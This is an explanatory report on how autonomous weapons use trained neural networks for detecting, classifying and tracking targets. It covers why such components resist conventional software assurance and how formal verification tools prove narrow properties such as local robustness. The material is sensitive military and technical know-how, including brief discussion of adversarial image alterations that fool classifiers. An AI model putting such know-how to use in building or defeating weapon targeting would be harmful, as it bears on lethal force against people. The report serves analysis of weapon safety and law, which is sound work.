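# Verifying Learned Components in Lethal Autonomous Weapons, and the Choice Between Top-Down and Bottom-Up Design

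## Autonomous weapons, learned components and what verification means

A lethal autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person switches it on, can find and attack a target with no further human action. Such weapons appeal to militaries mainly because they can keep working where jamming or distance has cut the radio link to an operator. Some contain learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error rather than from a programmer's instructions. Engineers have well-established methods for checking ordinary weapon software, but those methods depend on somebody having written the behaviour down. Whether engineers can adapt them to trained parts, or find other methods that work, matters a good deal because a failure could cause what the US military calls an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders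 or operators did not intend to target.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The US Department of Defense's definition is used well beyond the Pentagon, though, and is precise enough to work with. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Selecting a target means identifying it for attack, and engaging it means attacking it. A weapon that needs no further input to attack is still autonomous if an operator can watch and call off the attack, in which case it is classed as operator-supervised.

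A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, so a weapon launched to attack any tank of a given model is autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) treats this exclusion of broad classes as only suggested by the Pentagon's examples, but the directive's glossary states it explicitly. The article also describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether the commander's original choice still covers each one.

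One example of an autonomous weapon is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that from the early 1990s could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because the weapon itself selects which radar to attack. The standard example of a semi-autonomous weapon is a fire-and-forget missile, which guides itself to an aircraft or tank that the operator has chosen.

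Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend on how it is used as well as on its hardware. The directive counts some missiles that lock on to a target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Just Security cites another example, the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. The drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Users thus operate what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

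These definitions may change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, so the January 2023 wording is still the one to use.

### Where the learned components sit

The learned components at issue are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Their outputs depend on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. To train a network, developers give it examples with known answers and compute an error, a single number that measures how far its outputs are from those answers. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples until the network also does well on examples it was not trained on.

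People supply the known answers for a network that recognises objects in pictures. They draw a box around each object in each training image and label it, and a missing box or a wrong label can damage the result, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains. Components that learn by trial and error need no labels. Their developers write a scoring rule, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards actions that score well. In most systems the weights then stay fixed, but continual learners go on updating after deployment. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* does not count any of the recent battlefield incidents it describes as a case of continual learning.

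We can see where such components are used by following one attack by a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. In this example, its task is to destroy a tank.

The drone first has to *detect* something by marking a patch of the camera image as a possible vehicle. Next it must *classify* the patch as a tank, a truck or a tractor, and *track* it from frame to frame while both drone and vehicle move. A person or a machine must then *select* this vehicle as the one to attack and *decide* whether to go through with it, because an ambulance may have pulled up alongside or the crew may have climbed out with their hands up. The drone *fires* by diving and detonating. The last step is to *assess* whether the vehicle is destroyed and what else the blast hit, usually through another drone's camera, because the first drone is destroyed in the attack.

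Learned components are most common in the first three functions, while detonating on contact requires no learning. Automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that in May 2025 Russia began serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on its target by machine vision. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October 2026 review by Congress's audit office of ten of the US military's more than 300 AI projects. Their uses included identifying targets automatically and processing surveillance. Learned software can also be used for assessment. For example, Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system,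 streams live video with AI analysis.

That leaves selecting and deciding, which are disputed. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official says the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The same article describes a revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. CSIS adds that targets may be selected not on the drone but by separate software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to hundreds of drones. The paper proposes counting such software as an autonomous weapon in its own right.

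A semi-autonomous weapon can be heavily automated. The directive lets it acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself to the target, so long as an operator keeps the choice of target. These functions feed one another, so an early mistake can pass through all the rest. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) warns of this domino effect. If the classifier labels a tractor as a tank, the weapon may then track and hit the tractor accurately, with no sign of a malfunction after the first error.

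### Autonomy and learning are separate properties

Conn and colleagues object to the common practice of using "AI weapon" and "autonomous weapon" interchangeably, because it confuses automating a function with the technique used to automate it. Their example is the anti-personnel mine, which attacks whoever steps on it but contains no AI. The US directive does not apply to mines, but they still illustrate the distinction. The Harpy's task doesn't require learning either, because a radio receiver and a stored list of signal characteristics are enough to identify a radar. When the Pentagon issued the current directive, an official said that not all autonomous weapon systems would incorporate AI (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

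The reverse is just as common. The Tyuvik's developers describe a drone that strikes autonomously only after its operator has determined the target. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, drones that lost their radio signal could keep flying, use computer vision to recognise and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. According to Just Security, however, operators had picked the final target groups on their screens.

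Evidence for weapons that are both learned and autonomous is weaker than headlines suggest. Ukrainian intelligence classed Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Homeland Security Newswire traces details of that story to a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. It also describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The wreck held an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself. A missing antenna suggests that nobody was steering at the end, but an operator could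 still have chosen the target before launch. CSIS has said both that no one has fielded complete autonomy on board a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Such weapons probably exist in small numbers, but how much of the target selection they do is not publicly known.

Learning affects how hard a component is to verify, while autonomy affects what happens when verification misses an error. In a semi-autonomous weapon, a person can still reject a target that a trained classifier proposes. In an autonomous weapon, the same classifier's error can lead to an attack without a person having the chance to reject the target.

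Designers also have to decide how much of the weapon's behaviour to leave to training. In top-down design, they start from explicit rules or principles and build the system to apply them. In bottom-up design, the system learns acceptable behaviour from examples, rewards or experience. A hybrid design combines learned components with explicit rules that limit or check them.

### Verification, validation, and test and evaluation

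Verification checks that a system meets its written specification. Validation checks that a system which meets its specification also does what its users need in the real world. The National Academies distinguish whether "the system is built correctly" from whether "the right system" was built. Test and evaluation supplies evidence for both by running trials, during development and then under realistic operating conditions, and judging the results. Official documents often list the terms together, as NSPM-11 does in ordering standard methods for "Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation", which makes it easy to forget that a system can pass one check and fail another.

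Suppose an army orders a classifier for six types of armoured vehicle that it expects to face. The contract requires the correct label on at least 95% of 10,000 images that the network did not train on. Engineers run the test, and the classifier passes with 96%. This is sound verification, because it shows that the classifier meets its specification. But the army then fights a different force, which mostly uses pickup trucks with machine guns bolted to the back. The classifier has no category for armed pickups and cannot tell one from a farmer's truck. It is useless for the job because the specification named the wrong vehicles. Validation is meant to catch this problem by checking whether the classifier suits the job it will be used for.

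More testing on the same six vehicles, whether with another 10,000 pictures or in a field trial, would only confirm the 96%. A trial with the vehicles the enemy drives would quickly expose the mistake. For this reason the directive calls for trials in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, as well as laboratory tests.

### How engineers assure conventional software

Industries where failures can kill people have settled on a common routine for hand-written software. The National Academies describe it as a sequence that runs from hazard analysis to certification. The sequence is easiest to follow with a hypothetical example, such as an ordinary guided missile.

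Engineers begin with hazard analysis. They list the ways the missile could hurt someone it should not, and what might cause each. For example, the seeker might lose its target and the missile fly on towards a village. They estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is to decide where to put their effort, and then choose a safeguard, which in this example is to disarm the warhead.

The team writes the safeguard as a testable requirement: if the seeker has had no target for two seconds, the software must disarm the warhead within half a second. Programmers write the code, and the team records which lines implement the requirement and which tests exercise them. With this record, the team can find missing safeguards, where a requirement has no code, and can also find code that no requirement calls for, which someone must justify or delete.

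Testers then simulate target losses of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds and check whether the warhead disarms only in the second case. While the tests run, a tool measures code coverage, the share of the program's lines and branches that the tests have executed. If no test has triggered the disarm branch, the coverage report shows that. Stricter forms of coverage require tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Full coverage means that the tests have run every part of the program, but it doesn't prove the code correct, since a line that works in a test can still be wrong for some other input. Engineers also use static analysis, which examines code without running it, and model checking, which searches the possible states of a model of the system for any that break a requirement.

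Parts that work on their own can still fail together. Integration tests connect the seeker, computer and fuze on a bench and feed them simulated signals. This catches faults such as one part sending times in milliseconds to another that treats them as seconds. Last come operational trials, in which ordinary troops fire the missile at realistic targets among decoys and jamming.

The results go into an assurance case, which is a structured argument that uses evidence to show the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In some fields an authority must certify the system before anyone may use it. Monitoring continues once the system is in service. When the software changes, engineers use the traces to find which requirements the change affects and which tests to repeat.

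All of this depends on being able to trace any behaviour of the missile to the written requirement that called for it and the lines of code that produce it. But a trained classifier's code only multiplies and adds. No line contains an instruction for recognising a tank, and the closest thing to a full specification of what counts as one is the labelled images from which the network learned.

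## Why learned components resist conventional verification

Suppose the engineers who built the missile must now make sure that a tank-hunting loitering munition does not attack ambulances. The munition relies on a trained image classifier to label the vehicles below it, and the team follows the same routine as before.

### Do not engage ambulances

The hazard analysis is straightforward. The classifier might label an ambulance as an armoured vehicle. The team ranks this hazard as severe because international law protects ambulances, and intentionally attacking one that carries a protected emblem is a war crime. The safeguard is a requirement that the weapon not engage ambulances.

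But a requirement has to be testable. A clock can measure two seconds without a target, but no instrument can measure whether a vehicle is an ambulance. The team could define an ambulance as any vehicle that shows a red cross, red crescent or red crystal, the emblems that the Geneva Conventions protect. This definition misses an ambulance with mud over its emblem and includes an ammunition truck that soldiers have disguised with a painted cross. Aid organisations also use many logos of their own, according to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*. If the munition carries a thermal camera, a painted cross may hardly show when it is the same temperature as the door around it.

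So the team collects thousands of pictures, labels the ambulances in them and trains the classifier. As with tanks, these pictures have to take the place of a specification, and the team cannot trace the requirement to any lines of code. Whatever the network has learned about ambulances is stored in weights that it also uses to recognise tanks and tractors.

Code coverage doesn't help either, because a single picture usually makes the computer run every line of the network's code, so coverage reaches 100% on the first test. Some testers therefore measure neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test picture has switched on. Neurons are the network's small units of arithmetic, and many output zero until their input crosses a threshold and switches them on. A toy network with ten neurons, each either on or off, has up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, but two pictures could switch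 on all ten neurons between them and give full coverage after testing only two patterns. Even testing all 1,024 would not cover every situation, because many different pictures produce the same pattern.

Suppose a field trial shows that the classifier labels snow-covered ambulances as armoured trucks. In the missile, a programmer would edit a few lines of code and use the traces to decide which tests to repeat. To correct the classifier, the team adds pictures of snowy ambulances to the training data and retrains the network. Retraining can change any of the network's weights, so its behaviour on tanks in summer may change too. Engineers call it a regression when a fix in one place breaks something in another.

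In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) measured a regression of this kind. They retrained public object detectors on civilian drone images of Chinese cities, then tested them on military images from France and Norway. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more targets with fewer false alarms. After retraining, one detector's score rose from 17.5 to 27.1 on aerial images but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 on images taken from the ground.

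Retraining can also improve a network much less than its accuracy on clear pictures suggests. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, retrained part of a general image classifier to recognise 18 types of military vehicle. Its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0%. They then covered the pictures with increasing amounts of artificial snow. Average accuracy across all snow levels was 54.0% of the clear-picture accuracy before retraining and 36.0% after, which works out to about 30% and 32%. Retraining therefore raised accuracy by 32 percentage points on clear pictures but by only about two, on average, in snow.

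These difficulties have several separate causes. Some are limits in principle, which no future technique will remove, and others are limits of current methods.

### The missing specification

Nobody can collect data for every possible combination of inputs, so a specification made of examples is always incomplete. Engineers have to assume that an input between two training examples will produce an output between the outputs for those examples. The National Academies note that some learning algorithms do not easily satisfy this assumption.

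A network trained on incomplete examples can also learn the wrong rule. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) describe a case in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, a survey for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. Image-analysis software had learned to tell American from Russian military equipment by whether the picture was brightly lit. The labels were correct and the network reproduced them, but the rule was useless for identifying equipment. "If the intelligence is in the data, then so too are the bugs," they wrote. Testers can look for such shortcuts by changing a picture's background and checking whether the answer changes, but they will find only the shortcuts they think to test for.

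Nobody can write a complete specification for a category like "ambulance", even in principle. This limit also applies to hand-written classifiers, and it is why developers turn to training.

Some narrower requirements can be tested. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) includes a demonstration in which a standard detection algorithm marked the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. A team could therefore write and test the requirement "do not recommend a strike where a protected emblem is clearly visible", and a Just Security article proposes similar pass/fail tests. According to that article, the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers and other humanitarian actors. This omission is a policy choice that officials could correct with present technology.

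### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies trace it to gaps in the training data, to simulated training images that differ from real ones, and to rare cases becoming common. For example, if one vehicle in 1,000 in the training data is an ambulance, a classifier can be right 99.9% of the time without ever recognising one. After a bombardment, one vehicle in ten on the same road may be an ambulance, and the same classifier would then be wrong 10% of the time because it would miss every ambulance.

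In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO measured the effect for vehicle detection from drones. They trained a detector on infrared images from three public datasets, mostly taken from 80 to 120 metres up, then tested it on other images from those datasets and on two new datasets. One of the new datasets, Kust4K, looks much like the training images. The other, VTUAV, comes from drones flying at 5 to 20 metres, so the vehicles appear larger and from a different angle. The score is again a form of average precision, in a strict version that also rewards accurate boxes around the vehicles.

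| Test images | Trained on the three original datasets | With real training images from the two new datasets added |
|---|---|---|
| The three original datasets | 63.3 | 63.8 |
| Kust4K (similar view) | 50.8 | 67.5 |
| VTUAV (much lower altitude) | 25.6 | 52.3 |

Part of the fall from 63.3 to 25.6 may be because VTUAV is a harder dataset, so the two VTUAV scores make a fairer comparison. The detector scores 52.3 on VTUAV with suitable training images and 25.6 without them. Adding those images did not lower its scores on the original datasets, so retraining does not always cause a regression. The detector had only one category, "vehicle", so it did not have to tell an ambulance from an armoured truck.

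Changing the camera can reduce a learned detector's accuracy. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained detectors to find drones in thermal images, using footage of the same flights from two cameras with different viewpoints. On the first camera's images, a detector trained on that camera scored 0.690 out of 1, while one trained on the second camera scored only 0.459. On the second camera's images, the detector trained on the first camera scored 0.614, almost as high as the 0.625 scored by the one trained on the second. On some test images, detectors trained on quite different datasets did better than the one trained for those images. Engineers therefore cannot tell whether a change will reduce accuracy just from knowing that it has occurred, so they have to test its effect.

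A detector can lose almost all of its accuracy on unfamiliar images. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025), a detector scored 0.608 on a standard dataset, where 1 means that it marked exactly the right pixels. On satellite images of tiny ships, it scored 0.001. The change of scene was extreme, but the result shows that a respectable test score does not guarantee any minimum performance elsewhere. The detector with the best test score also may not be the best one in the field. *SULAND v2* (2026) compares detectors of surface landmines, and their ranking changed when the test images came from outside the training conditions. Larger models did not consistently solve the problem.

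Where engineers can foresee the new conditions, distribution shift is a limit of present methods, and more data, including artificial data, can help considerably. Eker and colleagues used image-generating software to turn colour photographs from VTUAV into imitation infrared images, and training on these raised the VTUAV score from 25.6 to up to 40.6. However, one program moved vehicles out of their labelled boxes, and training on its images lowered the score to 21.1. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of 4% to 23% from using generated images, compared with training on the original data alone.

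Testing is limited in principle because no finite set of tests can include conditions that nobody has foreseen. A designer might add a second component that raises an alarm when an input is unfamiliar. But this detector usually has to be trained too, and networks tend to learn only the features that their training task requires. A network that separates tanks from trucks by their turrets does not need to detect markings on the doors, so an ambulance may pass as an ordinary truck without any alarm. The National Academies conclude that such detectors rely on assumptions about future novelties, and that nobody can check these assumptions before deployment.

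### Opacity

Engineers with access to a network can read all of its weights, but they lack a shorter, accurate description of what it computes that a person can follow. Haugh and colleagues saw many difficult steps between a list of the weights in layer 17 and a statement such as "the system seems to be recognizing cats by their ears and coloration". A full record of the network's internal state is too complex to understand, and a small part of it usually explains too little.

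Testers can count an opaque classifier's errors without knowing what caused them, but opacity makes it hard to say how far the results extend beyond the conditions tested. If engineers knew that the classifier recognised ambulances by their emblems, they would know to test it on ambulances with mud over the emblems. Without that knowledge, they have to try mud, snow, dust and whatever else occurs to them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also lists opacity among the limits on reliable evaluation. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that using a weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain is tantamount to blind firing and therefore unlawful.

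Developers can add software that explains a network's answers, but the explanations may be wrong. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes a classifier that correctly recognised a truck in a slightly altered picture. Its explanation module attributed the answer entirely to the cloudy sky behind the truck.

The opacity of neural networks is mainly a limit of present methods, because engineers can inspect the whole computation. But nobody has shown that every network has an explanation that is both short and accurate.

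### Small and deliberate changes to the input

Slight alterations to a picture, which a person would barely notice, can completely change a network's answer. The article by Amoroso and colleagues takes its title from an experiment in which networks labelled altered pictures of school buses as ostriches. Sensor noise can cause errors by accident, but an opponent may also search for harmful alterations. Engineers call these deliberate alterations adversarial inputs. A low average error rate offers little protection against them, because the opponent is looking for the cases where the network fails.

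Researchers have made some progress, but the National Academies found in 2025 that the most robust networks still gave the right answer for little more than 70% of pictures under attack on a well-established public benchmark. Amoroso and colleagues blame weaknesses inherent in current deep learning and conclude that no patch is available. That may be true of today's networks, but people recognise the altered buses easily, so the pictures still contain enough information for a correct answer, which suggests that the limit lies in present methods. For some networks, mathematicians can already prove that certain small alterations will not change the answer.

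### Interaction between components

Thermal cameras commonly adjust their contrast as the scene changes. In one sequence that Lenhard and colleagues examined, the contrast shifted abruptly, apparently because of this adjustment, and the detector lost a drone that remained visible in the following frames. The failure came from the combination of a camera that was probably working as designed and a detector that might have passed any test that used images with steady contrast.

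Conventional parts can also interfere with each other, but engineers can usually list what may pass between them, such as a time in milliseconds. A camera may pass any image to a classifier, so integration tests can only sample the possibilities. With a handful of components, this is a limit of present methods, since the team could fix the camera's contrast or train the network on sudden changes. Swarms are harder because the group's behaviour may not follow in any obvious way from that of one drone. The ICRC expects that users could predict the group's behaviour only as a set of probabilities. Weapons also interact with the enemy's systems, which testers seldom have on their range, and better test methods will not change that.

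### Learning after fielding

If a component keeps learning in service, the network in use is no longer the one that was tested. Haugh and colleagues pointed out that testers would then have to judge what the system might become as well as what it is now. The ICRC considers weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can reliably direct them at a military target, if machine learning can change how they function after an attack has begun.

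Testing a network's current weights cannot, even in principle, verify its future weights unless something restricts how they may change. Developers can avoid the problem by freezing the weights before testing, but a frozen classifier goes out of date. The National Academies conclude that systems in an open world, where new kinds of object keep appearing, need people to continually collect data on the new objects and retrain the network. Ukraine already trains targeting models on battlefield data within its Delta system, according to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*. A force that works this way replaces continual learning with frequent retraining, and every new version can bring regressions. Each country's rules for modified software determine how much of the testing and approval the force must then repeat.

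### What war adds

Pictures of an enemy's vehicles are scarce, and armies keep many of them secret, whereas a company that builds driverless cars can photograph almost any road. COCO, a standard civilian dataset, has 328,000 images. The military dataset that Liezenga and colleagues used has 3,316 frames, and only members of their European project may use it. Van Woerden and colleagues had about 50 pictures of each vehicle type, 16 of them for training.

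Civilian data is a poor substitute for battlefield data. In tests by Liezenga and colleagues, the best public detector scored 29.3 out of 100. Some of the shortfall came from harmless errors, such as drawing a box around a tank but leaving out its gun barrel. But on small objects seen from the air, no detector scored above 10 on a stricter version of the measure. According to Just Security, the battlefield data that exists mostly shows combat and lawful targets, so ambulances and aid convoys are among the things developers have the least data on.

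In war, the opponent also adapts. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that accuracy on a test set can inspire too much confidence, because relying on it assumes that future data will resemble past data. An enemy has reason to break that assumption. If the enemy learns that a munition spares vehicles with a red cross, it may paint red crosses on its ammunition trucks. If the developers respond by giving the emblem less weight, they put real ambulances at risk. More training images cannot solve this problem, because the two vehicles may look identical. *A next generation protective emblem* considers a new emblem with an encrypted signal that a receiver could authenticate, which would shift the problem from recognizing the emblem to controlling the signal.

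People are even harder to classify than vehicles. Investigators can usually establish after a strike whether a vehicle was an ambulance, but whether a person was a lawful target can depend on facts that no picture contains. The law protects fighters who are surrendering or wounded, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC holds that classifying someone as a combatant requires judgements about context and values that are hard to reduce entirely to a formula. Without an agreed correct answer for each image, a score of 95% means only that the classifier agreed with its annotators 95% of the time. This is a limit of principle, and it applies to hand-written rules as much as to trained networks.

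### Human soldiers are not verified either

A defender of autonomous weapons could reply that nobody has verified a human soldier. Armies rely on training, orders and punishment, and people still make terrible mistakes. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) cites Kunduz in Afghanistan, where a 2015 attack hit a protected facility even though GPS data had been transmitted. In 2026 a missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 165 schoolgirls. Internal US investigations reportedly found that the school was mistaken for a military base because of outdated data, and called this human error. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* questions whether anyone can separate human error from the AI systems that shape targeting, but the AI's part in this strike is unclear.

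The reply is right that proof is too high a standard. If a learned component made fewer such mistakes than soldiers do in the same conditions, the lack of a proof would be a weak reason to reject it. But an error rate measured on a test range holds only for similar conditions. Soldiers can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, but most could apply the order "do not attack ambulances" to a hay cart carrying a stretcher without having seen a labelled picture of one.

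Machine errors also repeat in a way that human errors often do not. If one soldier misjudges a vehicle, another may recognise it, but a thousand munitions with the same weights will all give the same wrong label to the same image. Amoroso and colleagues add that weapons that outperformed competent soldiers on average could still make disastrous errors that a human operator would have prevented. This is a good argument for keeping an operator involved, but it does not show that soldiers working alone are safer. Settling that would require error rates for soldiers and machines in the same realistic conditions, including an enemy trying to deceive them.

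## What can be proved about a neural network

Nobody can prove that a classifier will recognise every ambulance, but researchers can prove narrower statements about a neural network, some of which cover infinitely many inputs. The technique is called formal verification. An engineer writes down a set of inputs, X, and a set of acceptable outputs, P. The claim to prove is then

f(x) ∈ P for every x in X,

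where f(x) is the network's output for the input x. A program called a verifier looks for a proof, or for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output falls outside P. If it finds neither, it runs out of time or gives up.

A network that passes a million tests may still fail on an input that lies between two tested ones. A proof rules this out, but only for the set of inputs and the property that the engineer specified.

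### Local robustness

For image classifiers, the usual property to verify is local robustness, which means that small changes to a picture do not change its label. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network locally robust at a picture x, for a distance δ, if

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for all i.

Here xᵢ is the i-th number in the picture. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has one each for red, green and blue. Computers usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If δ is one step on this scale, each number may rise by one, fall by one or stay the same. A person could not see the difference, but these changes allow about 3³⁰⁷² different pictures, a number with more than 1,400 digits, so nobody could test them all.

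A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest. To prove that a picture of an ambulance keeps its label, a verifier must show that the ambulance score stays above the score for tank, and for every other label, on every picture in the set.

Local robustness does not require the label to be correct. A network that labels a picture of an ambulance as a tank can be locally robust at that picture, because the label stays the same after every small change. Researchers who report results for a whole test set therefore usually count a picture only if the network also labels it correctly.

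### Exact search

Most verifiers combine two approaches, exact search and bounding. Exact search relies on the simple arithmetic inside each neuron. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and then, in many networks, applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the neuron is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero.

If we knew which neurons were active, the whole network would reduce to linear equations. A standard method called linear programming could then determine whether any input in the set breaks the property. We don't know which neurons are active, so the verifier tries the possibilities:

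1. It assumes that a counterexample exists and writes this down as a constraint.
2. It picks a neuron, assumes that it is active and checks whether the constraints can still all hold. If they can, it goes on to another neuron.
3. When it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and assumes that the neuron is inactive instead.
4. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is proved. If one branch yields a solution for the whole network, that solution is a counterexample.

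A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of neuron states, which is about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows. In practice, their algorithm, Reluplex, avoids checking most of the combinations. It allows neuron values to violate the ReLU rule temporarily and then repairs them, splitting a neuron into two cases only after five repairs. Often, once it had split about 10% of the neurons, the constraints determined the state of all the others.

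Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice as a switch, s, which is either 0 or 1. If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s and y ≤ z − l·(1 − s).

Setting the switch s to 1 forces y to equal z, and setting it to 0 forces y to be zero. A general-purpose solver can then search over the switches. This works best on small networks, because each undecided neuron adds a switch.

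### Bounding

Bounding methods avoid this search by computing a range that is certain to contain the output. Suppose a tiny network computes y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The difference is smallest when x₁ is as low and x₂ as high as possible, which gives 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. It is largest in the opposite case, at 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and y lies in [0.1, 0.5]. If y is required to be positive, the lower bound of 0.1 proves that it is for every pair of inputs in these ranges.

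The ranges can also be much too wide. Consider ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1, with x between 0 and 1. The identical terms cancel, so the output is always 0.1. But simple interval arithmetic bounds each term separately by [0, 1], as if the first could be 0 while the second is 1. This puts the difference in [−1, 1] and the output in [−0.9, 1.1], so the bounds cannot prove that the output is always positive. In a deep network, this excess width builds up from layer to layer.

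One remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of ranges. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x, so the verifier can write the output as x − x + 0.1 and cancel the two terms. When a neuron's input may be positive or negative, the verifier bounds ReLU above and below with straight lines. For example, if z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2.

Another remedy is to split the input range and bound each piece separately. If we cut the range from 0 to 1 into 11 equal pieces, the two terms can differ by at most 1/11 within a piece. The output is then at least 0.1 − 1/11, or about 0.009, so it must be positive. Cutting each of five inputs into 11 pieces would give 11⁵ = 161,051 boxes, which a computer can handle. With 3,072 inputs, the number of boxes would have about 3,200 digits. For images, verifiers therefore usually split neurons into active and inactive cases, as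 in exact search, and compute new bounds for each case. The best current tools use this combination, called branch and bound.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Before Reluplex, specialised tools could verify only very small networks, such as ones with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks with 300 neurons each. These were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The networks took up less than 3 megabytes and could replace the table of more than 2 gigabytes that had stored the advice.

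Each network takes five numbers: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system selects the advice with the lowest score.

The researchers checked ten properties, some of them on many networks, for a total of 171 cases. They proved the property in 130 cases, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time in five. For example, they proved two properties on all 42 networks checked, both requiring that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead.

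Another property stated that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the requirement was wrong. A different counterexample showed a real disagreement between a network and the original table, and the developers planned to correct the network by retraining it.

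Proving one property across 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing. Computing time rose steeply with the size of the input set. At one test point, proving local robustness took six seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

These proofs cover the advice the networks give, not whether aircraft following it will avoid each other, which Katz and colleagues left to future work. The proofs also assume that the sensors measure the five numbers correctly.

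### What verifiers can do in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The annual competition runs all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. It has grown from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 13 ranked tools in 2026.

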